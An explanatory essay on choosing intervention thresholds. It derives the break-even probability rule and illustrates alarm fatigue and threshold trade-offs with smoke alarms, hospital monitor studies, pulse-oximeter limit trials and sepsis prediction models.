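# Setting intervention thresholds when interventions are cheap but not free

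## When an intervention is worth its cost

An intervention threshold is the level of estimated risk at which something stops, overrides or replaces what an automated system would otherwise do. Many AI systems have one. For example, driving software returns control to the driver, and a coding agent waits for a person's approval before deleting files. A lower threshold leads to more interventions, which prevent more harm but also interrupt more work that would have gone well. Whoever sets the threshold decides, knowingly or not, how many needless interventions one avoided harm is worth.

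A household smoke alarm sounds when the smoke at its sensor passes a fixed level, which a frying pan can produce as easily as the first minutes of a house fire. In a 2010 poll cited in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a report from the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), 73% of people whose alarm had sounded blamed cooking. Each of these alarms is a minor nuisance, usually solved by opening a window, but after enough of them some people take out the battery and lose the alarm's protection altogether. Among alarms that were present at a fire but stayed silent, NFPA found that 46% had missing or disconnected batteries, and nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnection. In a survey of 1,060 US households for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2024), 8% thought at least one of their smoke alarms was not working, and 27% of that group had disabled alarms on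 purpose.

### The vocabulary of detection

In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) describes a threshold as converting evidence that varies by degree into a yes or a no. Choosing a threshold is difficult because harmful and harmless cases produce overlapping evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with the eye disease glaucoma. In its drawing, pressure readings run from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A clinic that treats everyone at 30 or above will treat some healthy eyes and miss some diseased ones.

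An intervention is a false positive if no harm would have followed without it, and a harmful event that triggers no intervention is a miss. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only evidence that better separates harmful events from harmless ones can reduce both. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of harmful events a detector catches against the share of harmless ones it flags at every possible threshold, but it doesn't determine which threshold to choose. In a breast screening example from Swets and colleagues, acting on a 5% chance of cancer might find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women, while acting on a 2% chance might find 95 and alarm 50.

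Both of those rates describe the detector. Someone who hears an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this alarm is true. That is the positive predictive value, the share of interventions that were needed, and it depends on the base rate, which is how often harmful events occur among all the moments or actions checked. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the formula, which follows from Bayes's theorem:

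positive predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When harm is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Swets and colleagues describe a detector of plastic explosives in airline luggage that caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of other bags. They report an estimate that in ordinary operation it would have produced five million false positives for each bomb found. They also describe HIV screening at a company where about 3 in 1,000 employees carried the virus. Employees who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test still had only a 13% chance of being infected. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, make the same argument about cars. Engineers can build collision warnings with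 high detection rates and low false-positive rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the warnings will precede one.

Researchers on automation distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it is silent. False positives reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. Botzer and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and others in which people answered alarms more slowly and less often when the positive predictive value was low, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect.

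### The break-even rule

Suppose that harm will occur with probability p if nobody intervenes. The harm costs L. An intervention prevents a share r of it, so r is 1 for a perfect safeguard and 0 for a useless one. A false positive costs C. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of pL. Intervening leaves (1 − r)L when harm was on its way and costs C when it was not. Intervening is cheaper when

p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)C < pL

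Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves (1 − p)C < prL, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It falls as the loss grows or the intervention becomes more effective, and it rises with the cost of a false positive.

The rule comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) asked how sure a doctor must be of a diagnosis before treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Substituting rL for B and C for H gives the expression above.

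Sometimes the cost is incurred whether or not the danger is real, as when a pause delays a task. The condition then becomes p > C/(rL). Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this version, with r set to 1, to explain why the body's defences so often respond when there is no danger. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal does best to flee from any noise with more than a 1% chance of coming from a lion. When C is small relative to rL, the two versions of the condition give nearly the same threshold. With C = 1 and rL = 8,000, the thresholds are 1 in 8,001 and 1 in 8,000.

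The assumption that r equals 1 matters much more. Nesse states that the lion calculation holds for a response that gives complete protection. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the treatment's efficacy in the denominator of their threshold, where r stands here. The threshold is therefore roughly inversely proportional to efficacy, so an intervention that works half the time needs about twice the probability of harm to justify it. They also multiply the harm of treatment by a weight for the patient's preferences, so two patients with the same disease and drug can rationally have different thresholds.

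A doctor can often order a test before deciding whether to treat, so Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor withholds treatment, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor treats at once, and in between the test is worth its risks. An automated system has the same middle option when it can ask a person for a quick check before it stops, though the check takes that person's time.

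The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold probability t implies that one miss is as bad as (1 − t)/t false positives. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of heart patients, uses this conversion to compare thresholds between 5% and 30%. At 5%, one miss is as bad as 19 false positives, and at 20% it is as bad as four. The conversion can expose unnoticed disagreements. Swets and colleagues cite a survey of medical directors at AIDS counselling and testing centres, in which a quarter would raise reduced life expectancy with a patient whose chance of infection was above 15%, while half wanted 95% or more. A 15% threshold implies that omitting one needed conversation is about as bad as having six needless ones, whereas a 95% threshold implies that one needless conversation is as bad as omitting 19 needed ones.

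### The least suspicious case decides

The p in the rule applies to a single case. A threshold admits every case above it, but moving it slightly changes the treatment only of the cases near it, so those are the cases where the expected benefit of intervening has to equal the cost. Interventions can be worth their cost on average even when the threshold is badly placed, because the benefits from a few clear emergencies can offset the losses from many interventions that aren't worth making.

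Swets and colleagues express this through the slope of the ROC curve. At any point on the curve, the slope equals the likelihood ratio of the borderline case: how many times more probable that evidence is when harm is coming than when it is not. In the glaucoma drawing it is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about one half at 20. The best threshold sits where the slope equals the odds against harm multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake in each kind of case. In the notation used here, with b for the base rate,

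slope = ((1 − b) / b) × (C / rL)

This is the break-even rule with the base rate separated from the evidence. Acting requires stronger evidence when the harm is rare, and weaker evidence when it could prevent a large loss. Swets and colleagues calculate how much the base rate alone can change the best slope, using HIV tests as an example. Test makers set their thresholds for screening donated blood and did not change them for other uses. Across the groups later tested, from low-risk donors to visitors at methadone clinics, infection ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 people. With costs held constant, the best slope falls from about 3,000 to near 1 as the infection rate rises across that range.

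With a 1% threshold, 99% of responses to noises that only just reach the threshold will be false alarms. An animal that follows the rule also flees from louder and clearer noises, so its overall share of false alarms will be lower. Nesse's conclusion that 99% of responses will be false alarms is therefore true only of the borderline cases.

People who set thresholds by feel tend to set them wrong. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using electrical eddy currents. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, so each technician was applying their own threshold. Botzer and colleagues told students the chance that a product was faulty and the payoff for each outcome, then let them set the threshold of a warning light. Settings in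 every group still missed the optimum, but they came closest when the students also saw the predictive values (how often a warning, or the absence of one, would be right). Botzer and colleagues also review earlier research, which consistently found that people move their thresholds in the correct direction but not far enough.

### A worked example

In this invented example, each harmful action by a system costs L = 10,000, and each needless intervention costs C = 1. One action in 100,000 is harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

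Ten million actions will include 100 harmful ones. The detector flags 95 of these along with about 100,000 harmless actions, so roughly one alarm in 1,050 is true. If an intervention prevents 80% of the harm, and the loss from a harmful action is 10,000 times the cost of an unnecessary intervention, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 0.8 × 10,000), or about 1 in 8,000. The average alarm is well above this threshold. In units of the cost of one unnecessary intervention, the interventions prevent losses of 760,000 and cost about 100,000.

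If the people who answer the alarm tire of it and act so rarely or so late that r drops to 0.05, the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 500. The detector and the danger haven't changed, so the alarm is still true one time in 1,050, but it now prevents losses of 47,500 at a cost of about 100,000. The alarm is worth its cost only when r is above roughly 0.105.

The realistic value of r depends on who or what responds. An automatic brake or a software block can keep r steady through any number of false positives, but a person probably cannot. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials have wondered whether even one true alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly, and one in 1,050 is about a fiftieth of that rate.

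The example so far compares having the alarm with having none, and the average alarm is the right basis for that comparison. Setting the threshold is a separate problem. Suppose the same detector, at a higher threshold, catches 90% of harmful actions and flags only 0.2% of harmless ones.

| Per ten million actions | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 90 | 95 |
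| False positives | about 20,000 | about 100,000 |
| Net gain if r = 0.8 | about 700,000 | about 660,000 |
| Net gain if r = 0.05 | about 25,000 | about −52,500 |

Lowering the threshold adds five true alarms and about 80,000 false ones, so only about one in 16,000 of the added alarms is true. Breaking even would take one in 8,000, so the added alarms lose money even when responders are fully alert. The higher threshold still saves more than it costs when r has fallen sharply.

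### What a false positive costs

In practice C bundles together several losses that behave differently, of which three recur in automated systems.

An intervention that cuts an action short also removes a learning signal, because nobody sees how the action would have ended. A system that learns from its own experience has less to learn from, and the people who run it lose a chance to find out whether the threshold was right, since the records can look identical whether or not the stop prevented an accident. Swets and colleagues raise a related problem in evaluating diagnostic tests, where the procedure that establishes the truth should be independent of the test under study. Interventions break that condition because they change the outcome that would have shown whether they were needed. Events on a real road or in a real patient's care can't be replayed, but researchers can run agents built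 on language models on the same tasks with and without the intervention. They can then count the failing runs it rescues (the recovery rate) and the succeeding runs it spoils (the disruption rate).

False alarms can also make users lose trust in a system. People remove the batteries from oversensitive smoke alarms. Swets and colleagues recount that the US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because the alarms were seriously distracting pilots and air traffic controllers.

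The third is the attention of overseers, the people whose job is to respond to alarms. Their time is limited, and a false positive uses some of it. It can also affect many people besides the one who hears the alarm. According to Swets and colleagues, a single aircraft that circles a busy airport after a wind-shear warning can strain air traffic control for several hours.

A lost learning signal is an ordinary cost and belongs in C, though over time it may also slow the detector's improvement. Lost trust and attention belong in C too, but they also lower r. Where an intervention works only if a person does something, r is the chance that the person responds, multiplied by the chance that the response is timely and correct. Distrust makes people less likely to respond. Overload does too, and it also makes their responses less likely to be timely or correct, as hospitals have measured among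 nurses who hear alarms all day. The damage extends to every later alarm, including those backed by strong evidence. In the invented example, each percentage point of r is worth 9,500 per ten million actions at the lower threshold. If the 80,000 extra false positives reduce r from 0.8 to 0.7, they cost 95,000 through weaker responses, on top of the 80,000 they cost directly.

The break-even probability therefore can't be computed just once from a fixed r. The threshold determines how many false positives people see, which affects r, and r determines where the threshold should be. Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier collision warning gives the driver more time, and so a better chance of avoiding the crash, but is more likely to be unnecessary, and that frequent unnecessary warnings reduce trust. Lowering the threshold may therefore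 raise r up to a point. Finding that point requires data on how people respond, which a specification for the detector alone does not contain. Swets and colleagues note that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate and did not mention false positives.

### Harm that cannot be undone

A harm is irreversible when no later action can restore what was lost, as with a death, the deletion of a file's only copy, or the release of a secret. The break-even rule has no separate term for irreversibility, but irreversibility affects the calculation through the rule's assumptions.

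The rule compares averages, which are a good guide when the same decision recurs many times and mistakes can be corrected. A designer can then start with a guess and, if the threshold proves too high, lower it after a few recoverable losses. When the harm is irreversible, the designer learns that the threshold was too high only after a loss that can't be undone. If the loss also ends the activity, because the patient has died or the regulator has closed the programme, there may be no later decisions to improve, so L has to include the value of everything the miss has ruled out. A false positive rarely does anything comparable, since a paused task can usually resume. That difference is a reason to start with a low threshold and raise it as evidence comes in. This will be slow, because a low threshold leaves fewer cases in which the designer can see what happens without an intervention.

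The other problem is that L is hard to estimate when the harm has never happened. False positives occur daily, so their effects are easy to measure, but a catastrophe that has not yet occurred has left no records. The frequency of the harm is nearly as hard to estimate. Completing 100,000 actions without a disaster does not show that disasters are rarer than 1 in 100,000, because even a rate of 3 in 100,000 would produce such a clean record about one time in twenty.

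When L is uncertain, the correct figure to use is the mean of its possible values, because the expected loss is proportional to L. A small chance of a very large loss can dominate that mean. In the invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that L is 10,000, as before, and a 10% chance that it is 1,000,000. The mean is then 109,000, and with r at 0.8 the break-even probability falls by a factor of about eleven, from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 87,000.

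Where people have to respond to the alarm, r limits how low a threshold can be justified by imagining a larger loss, because a lower threshold produces more alarms, which can reduce r. If r falls to 0.05, the break-even probability with the larger loss is about 1 in 5,500, which is higher than the 1 in 8,000 that applied before the catastrophe was considered. The break-even probability depends on L only through the product rL, so a sixteenfold fall in r cancels a sixteenfold rise in the loss.

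## Hospital alarms: bedside monitors and sepsis prediction

A bedside monitor tracks a hospital patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a preset limit. The alarm does nothing for the patient until somebody comes, so its value depends on r, the share of the harm that an intervention prevents. Researchers have filmed nurses to see how quickly they respond and whether previous alarms slow them down. Hospitals have also changed the limits and recorded the effect on the number of alarms and, less often, on patients. Sepsis alerts are a newer version of the same problem. Software scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and the hospital decides how high the score must be before the software interrupts a doctor or nurse.

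### How many alarms, and how many are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, because the hospital had restricted sound to the alarms it considered clinically important, but 381,560 were audible. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

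Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm disturbances, checking all seven electrocardiogram traces and, where necessary, the blood-pressure and oxygen signals. They classed 88.8% as false. The false-alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. Brushing one's teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. The 88.8% figure applies only to these six types of alarm, and a single patient with a weak electrical signal produced 45% of the alarms. The nurse scientists looked only at alarms, not at the hours between them, so they could not count disturbances the monitors missed.

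A true alarm can still be unnecessary. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, and the annotators confirmed 502 of them as true. Of these, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, after which guidelines call for drug treatment. Those 12 episodes were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died. About one in 320 alarms for this rhythm was therefore for an episode that called for treatment.

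For this reason many researchers count "actionable" alarms, meaning true alarms that led a clinician to do something or should have. The share of alarms that are actionable is the hospital equivalent of positive predictive value. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues) covers 24 observational studies of monitor alarms, in which this share ranged from under 1% to 36%.

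Some needless alarms occur because the default limit suits most patients but not the one being monitored. One San Francisco patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that a limit of 150 and a silent message for the irregular rhythm would have suited this patient better.

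### Timing the nurses

In 2010 a patient at a prestigious US medical centre died after a monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms. Drew and colleagues write that nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and that federal investigators named alarm fatigue, the usual hospital term for the cry-wolf effect, as a contributing cause. A single death shows that alarm fatigue can be fatal, but not how much it affects ordinary work.

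For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers classified each alarm from the recordings. In intensive care, 13% of the alarms for clinical conditions were actionable, compared with 1% on the ward.

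For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, the team then timed how long the nurse took to enter or to look in through a door or window. They also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. They excluded alarms from the first two hours of filming, which left 647 for the comparison. Times in the table are in minutes.

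| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, half answered within | Ward, three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modelled times double or triple from the top row to the bottom. In the observed ward data, nurses answered half of the alarms about as quickly after 80 needless ones as after a handful, but after 80, the slowest quarter waited nearly an hour or longer. An average would hide these long waits, which are the most likely to turn a treatable problem into an irreversible one. The bottom row covers only 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care, and its difference from the middle row was not statistically significant.

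Fatigue is also hard to separate from good judgement in this study. A nurse who has checked a restless child five times in two hours has reason to think the sixth alarm is also due to restlessness. The sample was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were, and either could affect both the number of alarms and the response time. The team filmed only on weekdays in the daytime, and mostly approached nurses whose patients had high alarm rates. Everyone knew about the cameras, although only four of the 36 nurses said this had made them respond faster.

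In *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), the same group later filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms. Their response time grew by 15% with each hour of the shift. If that growth compounds, as it does in the type of regression the team used, a response after eight hours takes about three times as long as one at the start.

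Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses reached actionable alarms in under a minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for all alarms, which complicates the cry-wolf story. They seem to have predicted well which alarms mattered, perhaps from the type of alarm and what they knew of the child. In effect the nurse is a second detector placed after the monitor, so r for the alarms that matter can be much higher than the average response suggests. But 50 alarms are too few to establish how often this second detector fails. Even if nurses had answered all 50 promptly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

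The 2017 paper suggests that long-term exposure to needless alarms may matter more than exposure over the last few hours. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster, which fits that idea, though they may instead have been less confident about which alarms they could leave. Evidence from adult patients is similarly mixed. Paine and colleagues describe a study of surgical patients in which nurses took 58 seconds to reach those with the most oxygen alarms and 42 to 45 seconds to reach the rest, but response time was not linked to the number of false alarms. A high volume of alarms may therefore slow nurses even when the alarms are true.

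Nurses report stronger effects than response times can show. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a study in which 93% said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study, a nurse compared alarm fatigue to building up a tolerance, "where your threshold for alarms increases." The same nurse described a patient whose blood pressure dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the blood-pressure alarm, and the patient survived but recovered less well than hoped. A nurse who responds late to an alarm may still prevent some of the harm, but a silenced alarm can't help until someone turns it back on.

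### Lowering the limit or adding a delay

Oxygen alarms are among the most common, and hospitals have two simple ways to reduce them. The readings come from a pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, which estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. A common default is to sound the alarm below 90%, and a hospital can lower that limit to 88% or 85%. A lower oxygen limit is a higher intervention threshold, because the patient must be in more danger before the alarm sounds. The hospital can also keep the limit at 90% and add a delay, so that the alarm sounds only if the reading stays low for, say, 15 seconds.

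Lowering the limit only moves the detector along its existing ROC curve, giving up true alarms to remove false ones. A delay adds new evidence about how long the reading stays low. A moving finger often disturbs the signal for a few seconds, while a dangerous fall in oxygen tends to last. Waiting can therefore remove more false alarms for each true alarm lost than lowering the limit does, but it also makes every remaining alarm sound later.

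*Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1997) reports a randomised trial of the lower limit, which is rare in this field. In a recovery room, 320 patients were assigned to a 90% limit and 327 to an 85% limit. The 90% group had 1,007 alarms and the 85% group had 395. But oxygen saturation stayed at or below 90% for more than a minute in 11% of patients in the first group and 20% in the second. For readings at or below 85%, the shares were 2% and 6%. The earlier alarm probably prompted staff to act before saturation fell further.

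The lower limit removed about 600 alarms, but about 13 more patients spent over a minute at or below 85%. That is about 47 fewer alarms for each additional patient with severe low oxygen. About a third of the alarms in the 90% group were false, and the share was similar with the lower limit (28%), so most of the lost alarms were true. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what a minute of low oxygen does to a patient who is already under observation, and the trial did not track lasting injury or death. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman concluded that they could not recommend 85% as a routine setting. They also calculated that a 15-second delay at the 90% limit would have removed 60% of the alarms, about as many as the lower limit did.

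The following year, *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1998) compared the methods directly on recordings from 200 surgical patients. The 90% limit triggered 1,535 alarms, 705 of them false. A six-second delay would have removed almost half. Lowering the limit to 85%, delaying the alarm by 18 seconds, or averaging the readings over 42 seconds would each have removed 82%, but the delay and the averaging removed more of the false alarms than the lower limit did. These results were calculated from stored data, so they could not show what happens to a patient whose nurse hears the alarm 18 seconds later. Paine and colleagues note that the main worry is a sudden, severe fall in oxygen.

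*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023) found a similar ranking for smaller changes, using four weeks of alarms from 562 patients in Helsinki. It estimated that lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% would cut oxygen alarms by up to 30%, an additional 10-second delay would cut them by up to 42%, and both changes together would cut them by up to 55%. The combined cut is less than the 72% sum because the delay alone would remove more than half of the alarms that the lower limit removes.

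For blood pressure, the ranking was reversed. Moving the limit from 80 to 75 would cut low-pressure alarms by up to 68%, but the delay would cut them by only 11%. A delay helps only when the reading can return to normal during the wait. The unit measured pressure with a cuff that inflates at intervals, so a low reading stands until the next measurement, and waiting a few seconds gives no new information.

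All of these figures are upper bounds, which Jämsä and colleagues call "hypothetical maximums." Nobody observed the patients, so the team could not tell which alarms mattered. A patient's reading may have stopped falling at 89% because the alarm brought someone. With the lower limit, the same patient might have dropped to 86% and set off the alarm anyway, or come to harm without setting it off. The analysis therefore measures how many interventions a new threshold would remove, but not how many necessary ones it would miss. One author worked for GE Healthcare, which made the monitors and collected the data.

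The same change also has different effects in different hospitals. *An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance* reports that lowering the limit from 90% to 88% cut oxygen alarms by 63% on a unit at Johns Hopkins, more than twice the maximum reduction in Helsinki. Another study of surgical patients found a 45% reduction. The effect depends on how many patients have oxygen saturation just below 90%, which varies from ward to ward.

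The alarm rate varies even more from patient to patient. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, simulated different settings on 962 patient records at the US Food and Drug Administration. Moving from a 90% limit with a 15-second delay to an 88% limit with a 25-second delay cut the alarm rate by 62%. At the original setting, a tenth of the patients accounted for 57% of the alarms. Looser settings produced fewer alarms but concentrated them further. With an 84% limit and a 45-second delay, the top tenth accounted for 82%. Most patients' bursts of alarms came and went during their stay. This favours adjusting the limit for a particular patient over loosening it for everyone, since most patients set off few alarms and would only lose protection. But adjusting the limit takes a nurse's time, and few nurses do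 it. In Helsinki, staff had changed the preset limit for only 2% of the alarms about a patient's condition.

### Did fewer alarms make patients safer?

In the Dutch recovery-room trial, the group with 61% fewer alarms had more low oxygen, so reducing alarms does not always make patients safer. Removing needless alarms may help nurses respond faster to the rest, but a hospital becomes safer only if that benefit outweighs the loss of the alarms removed. Checking this requires data on patients, and Paine and colleagues found that only five of the eight studies of alarm reduction had measured safety.

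Dartmouth's hospital in New Hampshire has the most encouraging results. Staff there had usually checked surgical patients' vital signs every few hours. In December 2007 the hospital began continuous monitoring on one unit and paged nurses only when oxygen saturation fell below 80% or the heart rate left the range from 50 to 140 beats per minute, with a 15-second delay for oxygen alarms. *Impact of pulse oximetry surveillance on rescue events* (Taenzer, Pyke and colleagues, 2010) compared the 11 months before the change with the 10 months after. Dartmouth Medical School (2010) reports that emergency rescue calls fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient days. Nurses received only about four alarms per patient per day.

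Dartmouth's wards differed from those in the Dutch trial, so its 80% limit may be less worrying than it seems by comparison. Taenzer and Blike (2012), in *Postoperative Monitoring*, found that Dartmouth's ward patients spent about 6% of their time below 90%, which is nearly an hour and a half a day. An alarm at that level would have sounded very often on wards where each nurse looks after several patients. However, the Dartmouth study only compared monitors set at 80% with no continuous monitoring. It is good evidence that four well-chosen alarms a day are better than none, but it can't show that four are better than eight, because it didn't test a more sensitive setting.

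When Dartmouth extended the system, outcomes improved on all the surgical units but not on the medical ones, although the settings were nearly identical. Reductions in rescue calls ranged from nothing to 65%. Taenzer and Blike report larger gains on wards with a higher baseline risk and heavier use of opioids, which can suppress breathing. On surgical units, more than three-quarters of the rescue calls were for breathing problems, which an oximeter can detect early. So the same threshold was worthwhile where the base rate was high and the alarm could help with the danger, as the break-even rule implies.

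Boston Medical Center, by contrast, started with too many alarms. Fox News (2015) reports that after it removed many low-level alarms on a 24-bed cardiac unit, weekly alarms fell from 88,000 to 10,000, or from about 520 per bed per day to 60. According to Paine and colleagues' review, the study behind the change, by Whalen and colleagues (2014), found an 89% reduction in audible alarms with no increase in adverse events. An engineering director at the hospital told PatientCareLink, in *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, that staff were now "keenly listening for alarms" and responded to more of them. A higher threshold should raise r in this way, but the evidence here is a staff impression without published response times to support it.

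A third hospital cut its alarms but saw no such change in its nurses' attitudes. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, adjusted 17 settings on the monitors of a 20-bed cardiac and transplant unit in Texas and retrained the nurses. Alarms fell from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient day. But 24 of the 39 nurses answered the same survey before and after, and their attitudes barely changed. Nearly all still said that nuisance alarms were frequent and reduced their trust in the alarms.

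This may be because almost the whole reduction came from types of alarm that the team had switched off, mostly for isolated extra heartbeats. Blood-pressure alarms, the most common type, fell only from 38 to 34 per patient day. Oxygen alarms rose slightly, from 9.6 to 10.0, even though the monitors now averaged the reading over 10 seconds. Nurses therefore still heard the most common alarms about as often as before. The unit had also moved to a new building with new monitors ten weeks before the change, and the nurses had many complaints about the equipment. The project shows that reducing alarms does not necessarily relieve fatigue. Sowan and colleagues did not measure response times or patient outcomes, so it is unclear whether patients were better or worse off.

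| Study | Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997) | Oxygen limit 85% instead of 90%, randomised | 61% fewer | More episodes of low oxygen |
| Taenzer and colleagues | New monitoring with an 80% limit | About 4 per patient day, no earlier count | Fewer rescue calls and transfers |
| Whalen and colleagues | Wider limits, low-level alarms removed | 89% fewer audible | No increase in adverse events |
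| Sowan and colleagues | 17 default settings changed | 33% fewer per patient day | Not measured |
| Jämsä and colleagues | Limit and delay, calculated afterwards | Up to 55% fewer oxygen alarms | Not measurable |
| Lansdowne and colleagues | Limit and delay, simulated | 62% fewer oxygen alarms | Not measurable |

Finding no increase in adverse events after changing alarm settings is limited evidence that the change was safe. Drew and colleagues recorded 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests in a month across 77 intensive-care beds. At that rate, a 20-bed unit would see about ten in a ten-week trial, and only some of those would depend on whether an alarm sounded in time. A new setting that caused one more death every few months would be almost impossible to notice. A hospital can therefore count within days how many alarms it has removed, but it may never learn whether removing them harmed patients.

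### Sepsis alerts and the cut-off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are common in patients who don't have it. Several companies and hospitals have therefore built models that calculate a risk score from the patient's electronic record every few minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's chosen cut-off, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who examines the patient and decides about tests and treatment. This cut-off is an intervention threshold, and two hospitals with the same model can choose different ones.

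Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health record systems, includes the Epic Sepsis Model in its software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. At a cut-off score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

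Eight examinations to find one case of sepsis might be worthwhile, given the harm a missed case can do, but the alert adds little. It flagged 33% of the sepsis cases and about 17% of the other stays, so an alert nearly doubled the odds of sepsis, raising the probability from a base rate of 7% to a positive predictive value of 12%. Doctors had also recognised many of the flagged cases already. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 patients flagged. This ratio is more useful than one in eight for setting the cut-off, because an alert about a patient already on treatment prevents little harm.

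Changing the cut-off could not have fixed this, because it only trades misses for false positives. Wong and colleagues summarised performance across all cut-offs with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. They found an area of 0.63, whereas guessing would give 0.5.

In a study of another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), patients did better when clinicians acted on alerts quickly. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed this machine-learning model as it monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of about 19%) when a clinician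 confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

However, nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. A doctor may confirm an alert sooner when the case is obvious, the ward is well staffed, or the doctor is generally more attentive, and each of these could improve survival without the software. The adjustment covers only recorded factors. Every patient in the comparison had both sepsis and an alert, so the study provides evidence about r, the value of a prompt response to a true alarm, but little evidence about where to set the cut-off, which also depends on false positives.

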